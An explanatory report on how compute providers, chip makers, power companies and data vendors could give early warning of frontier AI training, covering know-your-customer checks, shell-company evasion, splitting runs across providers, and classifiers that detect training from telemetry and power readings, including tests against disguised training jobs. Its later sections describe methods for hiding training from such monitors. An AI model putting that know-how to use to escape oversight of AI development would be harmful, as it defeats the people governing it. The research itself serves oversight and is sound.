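# Cloud Providers and Data Vendors as Early Warning Sources on Frontier AI Progress

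## Who supplies frontier AI developers, and what a warning would be about

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In late 2026 the largest American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX). To build a model, they buy chips, electricity and training material that people write to order, and they rent data centres. Their suppliers have contracts, invoices and machine readings that governments and the public do not see, and some of those records bear on what the next model will be able to do. Such information is early warning if it reaches a government or the public before the model's release.

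Outsiders otherwise rely on what developers disclose, voluntarily or because the law requires it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. It proposes that the firms renting out computing power act as intermediaries, keeping records on their largest customers and verifying some of what those customers do, much as banks already do with financial transactions.

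### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Developers spend heavily on it because a model's performance on its training objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, improves predictably as compute grows, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Compute is a fair guide to a model's general ability but a poor one to narrow skills. For example, according to the same paper, AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10²³ calculations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

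A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and training runs in total FLOP. The usual yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures computing in AI, lists the H100's speed on paper as 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold that President Biden set in October 2023 and his successor scrapped. A group of 100,000 would need just under six days. Real jobs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

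Training produces a model by starting with an enormous set of random numbers and adjusting them step by step until the model predicts its training data well. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections between them. Meta used 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3 405B, a frontier-scale model of 2024, and 32,000 to train the later Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Someone who warned about the Behemoth run would have been right about its size but wrong to expect a release.

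In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on expert examples, human judgements of its answers, and practice tasks that software or graders can mark. Much of what users notice in a model comes from this stage, such as whether it follows instructions, writes usable code, or keeps working on a problem for hours. Post-training can add a good deal of ability without another training run of the original size, so progress is harder to track by watching only the chips.

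Inference, the use of a finished model, costs very little per answer but a great deal across a billion users, so it competes with research for the same machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. Anthropic put a larger share into research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments rather than final training runs. When a supplier sees a developer's chips working hard, they are therefore usually running experiments or serving customers, not training the next model.

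### The supply chain and its records

Chip makers are the suppliers furthest from the finished model, and they get the earliest sign of it. Nvidia and AMD sell general AI chips, while Google and Amazon design their own, called TPU and Trainium. A chip maker can tell from its order book who bought how many chips, of which generation, and when they are due for delivery. The buyer is often a server manufacturer or a cloud company, but the chip maker may well know who the chips are ultimately for. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Chips typically go into service between half a quarter and two quarters after the sale, so an order gives months of notice, but only that somebody will have more computing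 capacity.

Data-centre owners have the lease and know the tenant's name and the building's electrical capacity. Power companies have the connection agreement and the meter readings. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its fleet, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the last figure and Nvidia's sales mix to calculate that the fleet was equal to about 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. A power company with a single large AI tenant could make a similar estimate without asking the tenant. Lenders also hold relevant records. Anthropic (2025) announced data centres in Texas and New York, to be built with Fluidstack, and Epoch AI later traced about $15.2 billion of construction loans for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity leased through Fluidstack.

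Compute providers rent out the chips and see more of a developer's work than its other suppliers do. Heim and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these providers hold at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They judged that this is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from other work and to measure how much compute a job has used. The provider would need the customer's code and data to learn what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that the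 three do learn such things, but better evidence that Anthropic thinks they could.

Data vendors supply human-made training data, grading rules, practice tasks and evaluations. Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a well-known vendor. A vendor's order sheet lists subjects, the expertise required of the writers, quantities and deadlines. Before a model's release, these are the only supplier records that show what the developer wants it to be good at, since the others show how much hardware the developer has.

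Model hosts offer a finished model to their own customers. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A host keeps records of who uses the model and how much, and it presumably needs some notice of a launch to set machines aside. That notice gives days or weeks of warning, while a chip order gives months.

### Who rents and who owns, late 2026

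The table lists the main supply arrangements as of late 2026. Fleet sizes are Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, each with the range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure. They are given in millions of H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same combined rated speed.

| Developer | Fleet in use, end of 2025 | Rents from | Data centres of its own or its parent's |
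|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; partnership with Amazon since February 2026; TensorWave contract reported November 2026 | Almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX, beginning October 2026 | Google's, for nearly everything |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave | Leased sites under its "Anthropic Direct" plan, with contracts from about September 2026 |
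| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | CoreWeave, Google, Nebius; Oracle, by press reports | Meta's, for most of its work |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Oracle, for a small share | SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis |

Most of the entries rest on Epoch AI's documentation and Forlini's account of Anthropic's prospectus. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) is the source for the Amazon partnership, and Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) is the source for the TensorWave contract, which covers 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. Epoch AI has so far covered only the largest American developers, not Chinese ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also build models, and Heim and colleagues listed all three among the large compute providers in 2024, so self-supply is probably common among Chinese developers too.

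When a developer supplies its own computing power, no outside provider holds the usage records, which contain most of the evidence. Google DeepMind trains its models on Google's machines, so those records stay inside the company. Google even designs most of its own chips, though it buys some from Nvidia. The only outside sources left are the power company, the chip suppliers and perhaps a lender. In the table, Epoch AI's ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta, because nobody outside knows how the two parent companies divide their machines between frontier research, advertising systems and cloud customers. SpaceXAI also supplies itself but has the narrowest range, because its parent is a listed company that has published detailed figures. Public disclosure can therefore partly make up for the lack of an outside provider. Heim and colleagues wanted any oversight scheme to treat an in-house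 provider like an outside one, so that a developer could not escape oversight by calling the use internal.

OpenAI and Anthropic each use many suppliers, none of which sees all of their work. Anthropic spent years building scheduling software that spreads its work across four kinds of chip and several clouds, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. It also plans to move a growing share of its compute to the leased sites, which partner firms will run. Some of the companies it rents from are direct competitors. Since May 2026, for example, it has rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from the parent of SpaceXAI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hold investments in Anthropic.

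Cloud contracts could provide early warning because they extend years ahead. The newsletter item *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Smaller deals are less dependable. According to the industry analyst Nick Patience, Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the provider Lambda after a missed deadline, and a contract with Nscale worth up to $44.6 billion depends on financing that is not yet in place. Counting every signed contract as future computing power would therefore overstate how much is coming.

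An authority that wanted to question the owners of most of the world's AI chips would need to contact only a few companies. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Two of them, Google and Meta, are also parent companies of frontier developers.

### What there is to warn about

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Earlier announcements had hinted at this. In May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the work of an internal version of its next model, Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public about five weeks later, and Axios' *AI is changing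 math* (2026) covered the release in early September.

The public therefore learned of these abilities from the developer before it could use the models. This was a form of early warning, and a generous one, but OpenAI chose the dates and the subject, and proving theorems reflects well on a company. A company that found its unreleased model had become much better at breaking into computers or designing pathogens would have weaker reasons to publish and some good reasons not to, while the people who would have to prepare (network defenders, health agencies, employers, universities) would want to know sooner. Suppliers are attractive as a source because their records build up whether or not the developer discloses anything.

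What a supplier could truthfully assert is another matter, and it helps to separate three claims of rising difficulty.

The easiest claim to support is that a very large training run is under way. For a known frontier developer, this is almost uninformative because some large run is nearly always in progress. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the year before, and Epoch AI estimates that a fleet of a million H100-equivalents can carry dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at the same time. The claim becomes informative when it specifies that the run is larger than earlier ones, or when the customer had not been counted among the frontier developers.

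That second case depends on who is running it. A provider knows the name on the contract, which is enough if the customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, but the public often does not learn the name. CoreWeave's filings identify its largest customer, which accounted for 72% of its revenue in 2025, only as "Customer A"; Epoch AI infers that this is Microsoft. The pseudonymous newsletter writer capefearadvisors noticed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the sellers' filings include Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, only in larger totals, while SpaceX disclosed its smaller deal with Anthropic by name and price, $1.25 billion a month. A government could fill these gaps in the public record by asking the suppliers. But when a customer signs through an intermediary or a shell company, the gap is in the supplier's own records, and asking the supplier will not fill it.

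Suppliers would find it hardest to warn about what a model will be able to do, and the ten results of August show why. According to OpenAI, the text the model generated to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's commercial rates. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion. A compute provider could have metered every chip that month and seen nothing unusual on the day the proofs came out. It would have had a better chance while the model was in training, but it would have been measuring FLOP, and no formula predicts from FLOP which theorems a model can prove. A data vendor with large orders for research-level proofs might have guessed that OpenAI was aiming at mathematics, but could not have told how far it would get.

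## Checking who the customer is

A business uses know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who a customer is, who controls it, and what it wants the service for. Banks have to do this by law. If compute providers did it too, a government could learn which company is behind a large order even when the contract is in an intermediary's name.

Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks in AI in 2023. Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a detailed scheme for the US government in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced chips. US rules have changed more than once since.

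### Egan and Heim's scheme

The scheme covers any provider with enough fast chips to support a training run above a set size. In 2023 that meant a handful of firms, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Only their largest customers would go through the full checks. Egan and Heim also wanted room to extend the scheme to companies that train on their own machines, such as Google and Meta, but thought the government would probably need a new presidential order to do so.

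Egan and Heim set the threshold in total FLOP because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data. They suggested starting at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer subject to the checks could afford to comply. A job's total grows as it runs, so the provider would set alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before passing the checks, the provider would cut off access. Egan and Heim expected this to be rare because they thought nearly all customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more.

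Under the 2023 proposal, government and industry would regularly review the threshold, lowering it if better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute and raising it if society became better at handling powerful models. Runs of GPT-4's size are no longer exceptional, so the original figure would catch many more customers today. Raising it would keep the list of customers short but miss developers who get good results from smaller runs. Two months after the proposal, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) supported the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's order, which no model had reached at the time.

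Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report only those that fit a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. Most of the warning signs Egan and Heim suggest concern who the customer is: a place on a sanctions or export-control list, directors or owners with strong ties to a country of concern, or money from an unclear source. One sign, a request for much more compute than developers typically use to build the leading models, concerns AI progress directly. A provider would therefore not have to report OpenAI for training its next model unless the order was unusually large even by OpenAI's standards. The scheme was meant to serve both export control and early warning, but as written it does more for export control.

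The sequence of checks comes from American banking law. According to Egan and Heim, banks largely ignored their duty to report transactions for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. They therefore wanted penalties large enough to matter, and suggested paying whistleblowers. They also considered lighter checks for all cloud customers, with the full procedure for those above the threshold. This is closer to what banks do, since they identify even their smallest account holders.

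### The procedure and what it adds to billing

The table sets out the procedure in order. The right-hand column draws mainly on the requirements that Egan and Heim proposed.

| Step | What the provider already holds | What it would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect identity | Name on the contract, billing address, payment details | Proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, names of directors and senior managers |
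| 2. Verify it | Often a credit check, if the order is large | Comparison with company registers at home and abroad |
| 3. Find the beneficial owner | Usually nothing | Name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of each person in control |
| 4. Screen against government lists | A check on the contracting company | The same check on its owners and directors |
| 5. Ask the purpose | Number and type of chips, how they connect, length of the rental | A short account of the project, and the names of anyone to whom the customer will re-let the chips |
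| 6. Set a risk tier | Perhaps a credit rating | A judgement on the whole file, with closer checks on riskier customers |
| 7. Keep watching | Chip-hours used | Alerts near the threshold, and comparison of actual use with the stated purpose |
| 8. Escalate | The power to suspend an account | A contact in government, and records of approvals and refusals |

Steps 5 and 7 take a provider little effort, because it already has most of the data. Step 3, identifying the beneficial owner, takes the most. A beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls a customer, whatever name is on the account. The US Treasury's definition, which Egan and Heim adopted, covers any individual who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it, directly or through others. Egan and Heim thought providers could get this information easily, since customers already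 have to give it to their banks. They also expected help from a Treasury rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the United States to report their owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider now has to rely largely on what such a customer tells it.

Screening a customer against restricted lists depends on knowing who owns it, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*, a September 2025 rule extended American export restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. The government suspended the rule for a year that November. Even when the rule is in force, a provider can apply it only if it knows who owns the customer.

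### A new company asks for 4,000 chips

If a company formed four months ago asks a provider for 4,000 linked H100 chips for three months, the bill comes to about $17 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. The company has to arrange an order that large with the sales team, which gives the provider a natural opportunity to ask questions.

Whether the provider has to question the company depends on the threshold. The order could deliver about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chips' rated speed, and perhaps half of that in practice. Under Egan and Heim's original threshold, the company would face the full procedure before its job started. Under the 10²⁶ threshold it would not, and the 50% alert would go off only if the provider used the rated speed in its calculation.

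If it does start, the first two steps take little time. The company sends its certificate of incorporation and the names of two directors, and the provider confirms both in the company register. This shows that the papers are genuine but gives the provider almost no idea of what the company does, because a four-month-old firm has no published accounts and no earlier customers to ask.

At the third step, the provider finds that a holding company in another country owns all the shares. It asks who owns that company and is given a name, which it may be unable to check if that country keeps ownership records private. Unlike the police, a provider cannot compel an answer. It can only refuse the sale, giving up $17 million and perhaps sending the customer to a competitor. Screening then finds nothing, as it nearly always will with a new company, because no government has had time to put it on a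 list.

The company says it is training a speech-recognition model. That is plausible and hard to disprove, and some providers sell "confidential compute", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. It is more useful to ask where the $17 million came from. If a well-known investment fund confirms that it put up the money, the provider has learned more than it could from the register. Egan and Heim suggested that a customer who cannot explain its funding might lose access.

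A cautious provider would put this customer in a high-risk tier and ask for the investor's confirmation before connecting the machines. It would do the same to many honest start-ups, which are also new, owned through holding companies, suddenly rich, and vague about their plans. If the confirmation arrives and the company asks for another 4,000 chips in the second month, the combined order would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP on paper, giving the provider a reason to review the customer again. If it still has doubts, it can suspend the account, but unless a law requires it to report the customer, it would have to weigh telling the government against its promise of confidentiality.

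### Shell companies and resellers

A shell company exists mainly on paper and often holds shares or signs contracts for somebody else. A reseller is a real business that rents computing power and resells it, so the original provider knows the reseller but may never learn who uses the chips. Egan and Heim recommend that providers ask customers about reselling, but each additional reseller is another company whose answers the provider has to trust.

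Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the best-documented recent case of both problems. It bought Nvidia chips in very large numbers and offered computing on them to others, so it was both a chip maker's customer and a compute provider. The suspicion concerns where the chips went, and nobody has publicly tied Megaspeed to a particular training run. But Nvidia had to check who Megaspeed was, just as a provider has to check who a new tenant is.

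A check of documents alone would probably have passed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to almost $3 billion in 2024, and its auditors gave it clean opinions. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, used the register to trace Megaspeed's shares to Swiftdata, a company formed in 2023 that owns all of Megaspeed and has the same sole director. Liang went to Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm, whose co-founder said he had worked there for more than four years and did not know either company.

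The register was also a poor guide to who controlled the company. It lists Alice Huang as a director only from March to November 2023. But Singapore's police opened an inquiry in February 2025 and investigated her as then chief executive, chairperson and one of the "key controllers", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They had interviewed her in person and impounded her passport, while a cloud company's compliance staff would have had only a form that she or a colleague had filled in.

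Much about the case is still only alleged. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement by the two departments reported in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other firms to its Entity List, which means they need a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but the rule does not state that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out.

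Nobody has proved that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the company's declarations, but they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, reported a financing link to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. That link would be relevant to who ultimately benefits, but would not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

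For KYC, the order of events matters more than the eventual verdict. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after investigators asked for its records, which suggests that the government's request, not Nvidia's own checks, ended the relationship. Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Liang.

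Borders slowed even the police, who wanted to know whether the servers had gone elsewhere after passing through Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that "We have no visibility beyond our borders" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). The ministry later complained that Supermicro, the American server supplier, had given limited cooperation despite repeated requests through the US authorities. In Malaysia, Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix imports its own servers and runs them in rented data centres, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). The owner of such a building knows its tenant but has no particular reason to know the tenant's customers.

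Investigators can sometimes find the person behind a company. In an unrelated case about server purchases, the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) names a defendant whom the police identified "through investigations" as the controller of a company. The charges are unproven. In both cases the work took months and required legal powers, while a provider has only days or weeks to decide on an order and has no subpoena power or detectives.

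### Splitting a run between providers

Structuring means dividing one activity into parts so that each stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where customers broke up their deposits to avoid the required reporting of cash transactions above $10,000. A developer could in principle split a training run the same way by renting computing power from several providers.

Egan and Heim thought a frontier-size run would be hard to split up unnoticed. Developers want all the chips in one place, where the connections are fastest. Large blocks of chips are scarce, and customers have to reserve them in advance. The bill runs to tens of millions of dollars, so each part of a divided run would still be a big order negotiated with a sales team. Few companies place such orders, which makes each one easier to notice.

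Some of this argument has weakened. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and researchers have since published training methods that let distant sites exchange results much less often. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, though the model was tiny by frontier standards and the company did the work openly. Post-training depends even less on closely connected machines, because much of it consists of a model attempting practice tasks, which machines can do with little contact between them.

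Structuring, or splitting a run across providers to avoid reporting, threatens the scheme mostly when the run is near the threshold. A run slightly above the threshold can be split between two providers so that neither sees anything reportable. A run 20 times the threshold would need more than 20 providers, each with thousands of suitable chips to spare, and there are not that many large owners. For early warning, structuring is less serious when the threshold is well below the frontier and quite serious when officials have raised it to match the largest current runs.

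Honest developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, split their work among providers too, so a provider cannot treat a customer's use of its competitors as a sign of evasion. Its own records also don't show the customer's total usage. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to exchange information, although competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other about customers. They pointed to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider could use it to learn that a customer near the threshold was also a heavy user elsewhere, without learning anything about its competitors' other customers.

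The method finds only matching entries, so two shell companies with the same hidden owner would appear as unrelated customers unless both providers had correctly identified the owner and listed the name. In their comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan describe a cruder measure that does not depend on names. Every six months, providers would tell the government how much compute they had contracted to each region, including jobs below the threshold. A sudden rise in one region might be a sign of structuring, but officials would not know which customer to ask about, and a three-month run could start and finish between two reports.

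## Recognising a large training run from outside

A provider may know who its customer is but not what the customer's chips are doing. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job the chips are running, such as training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data. It adds little to what a provider knows about OpenAI, which is nearly always training something, but it is more useful when a little-known company rents several thousand chips, says they are for serving a chatbot, and may be training a large model instead.

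### Why training has a rhythm

Chips train a model by repeating one cycle many thousands of times. Each chip runs a share of the training text through the model to get predictions (the forward pass). It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each of the model's numbers should change to improve the predictions (the backward pass). The chips pool these calculations, and each updates its copy of the model with the combined result. Inference, which is running a finished model, needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward pass at about twice the calculation of the forward pass, so training on a stretch of text takes roughly three times the energy of inference on it.

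No chip can start the next cycle until it has the pooled result, so the whole cluster works in step, at the speed of its slowest chip. Chips draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) gives the usual pace as 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements with a wider spread, from one cycle per second to one every tens of seconds. By its figures, the power draw of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would swing by about 67 megawatts each cycle.

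According to *EasyRider* (2026), a large training cluster may shed 80–95% of its load in a fraction of a second, and do so every few seconds. Few other users of electricity behave like this. An ordinary cloud data centre runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs with staggered starts, so its total demand changes over minutes or hours. Inference also makes power draw fluctuate, but irregularly, because users send requests at all times and the serving software regroups them at every step.

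Engineers have already detected a rhythm of this kind by accident. The American utility Dominion found a cycle of about 2.5 seconds in a year-long record of its grid, and people first mistook it for a stability problem, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). Such a rhythm could also link sites that look unrelated. When a developer spreads one run over several synchronised data centres, their power draw rises and falls together, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026). A grid operator with readings from all the sites might therefore notice a connection that each landlord or compute provider would miss. The timing would have to match closely, since plenty of unrelated runs have a cycle of about a second.

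### What a provider can read

Billing records are the least intrusive evidence, because the provider already needs them to send invoices. They list the type and number of chips and the hours of use, and a customer can hardly falsify them. The simplest classification that Heim and colleagues describe uses only these records. It treats a customer who rents tens of thousands of linked chips for months as more likely than other customers to be training a frontier model. But billing records show only what the customer could have done with the chips, and the same rental could support one large training run, a hundred experiments, or a popular chatbot.

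The layout of a cluster helps distinguish training from serving. Training needs faster connections between machines than serving does, and a provider knows which machines it has connected this way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups, which would be enough for answering users in text but not for exchanging training results. A customer who asks for thousands of chips on a single fast network, and says they are for a chatbot, may be paying for more than it needs. It may also legitimately want the freedom to change its plans.

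Providers can also see how much data moves over the network, when, and between which machines, but not what it contains. During training, the machines exchange a lot of data with each other in a regular pattern and very little with the internet, whereas a cluster that serves users communicates with the outside all the time. Providers can see these patterns even when they rent out "bare metal", where the customer runs all the software on the machines, because the provider still controls the network.

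Telemetry consists of routine readings from the hardware, such as how busy each chip is, its temperature and its memory use. Chips tend to stay evenly busy during training, while their activity varies during inference. Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers, large and small, and learned that they often already collect such data to understand customers' jobs and improve the service. Telemetry is harder to get from bare-metal rentals. It is also more sensitive than a bill, since detailed readings can reveal something about how the customer has built its software.

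How intrusive power measurements are depends on how detailed they are. A probe that takes millions of readings a second from one chip's power cable is much more intrusive than a meter at the edge of the building, which produces a single number for thousands of chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that used physical emissions and similar leaks to recover a model's design and weights (the numbers set during training), and even to reconstruct what users had typed. A provider that installed such probes would be asking customers to trust it with information this sensitive.

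A provider cannot learn at any of these levels what the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran, because that would require the customer's code and data. It also cannot tell whether the training is going well. Confidential-computing features, which hide a customer's data from the provider, may eventually help by letting the customer prove a chosen fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote about this approach in 2024, nobody had fully validated it in commercial use.

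A method that recognises only the classic training rhythm could also miss the post-training that made a new model better, because much of post-training consists of a model attempting practice tasks, which is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the signatures of training and inference may converge, which would make classification less reliable.

### Three tests in 2026

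In June, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings from the built-in monitoring interface on Nvidia's chips are enough to recognise a training run. They took nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

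They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not, and was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows (its false-positive rate). Changes over time were essential. In a separate check, about a third of 286 non-training set-ups had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training, so a single snapshot would not have told them apart from training.

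Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training jobs and then refitting the classifier to detect them. Once it had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The hardest disguises came from the last round, in which they designed the jobs with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Without prior examples of one of those disguises, the classifier's accuracy was between 43% and 87%. Disguised jobs that used several chips together were much easier to detect, at 99.6% or better.

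That last result is encouraging because frontier runs need many chips. But the "several" chips tested were eight at most, in a single machine, while a frontier run links thousands of machines through different network equipment. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to be at least as distinctive, which seems plausible, but they did not test it. They used only Nvidia chips, so their results do not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. More importantly for innocent customers, they did not test a service that answers many users at once, which is what a large innocent customer would typically be running, so the 3.06% could be too high or too low for such customers.

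The method also assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. That is reasonable when a provider monitors a tenant, because the tenant does not control the underlying machine, but a developer that owns its data centre also controls the software that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples at ten million readings a second, covering 17 openly available language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. The best clue was a short dip in power when the chip updates the model, which does not occur during inference.

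Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training in four disguises. They detected three of the four at least 99% of the time, even when the classifier had no examples of that disguise. Detection of the fourth fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but adding a rule aimed at the update dip raised it to 98% or more. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

All of these results came from one chip, and in the inference samples the models only read text and never generated it word by word, as a chatbot does. This probably did not make the test easier, because Rahman and Tajdari found that reading a prompt is the part of inference that uses the chip most like training does. But it leaves the most common kind of inference untested. Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would also be a major installation, and anyone who distrusted the owner would need regular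 access to guard the probes.

A meter on the building's power supply would be far simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied that option in October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using simulated data because data-centre operators keep their facility measurements private. In each simulated facility, one big job took 90% of the computing load and ran alongside eight small training jobs. The detector had to classify the big job as training or inference from five minutes of power readings.

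A real run does not keep a perfectly steady rhythm, because an overheated chip or a clogged network link can slow the whole cluster for a while. A test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% once the rhythm drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a tone as its frequency drifts. It caught at least 96% of the runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and came close to the best result theoretically possible on this data. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so a household-style electricity meter, which records use about every 15 minutes, would be useless for this.

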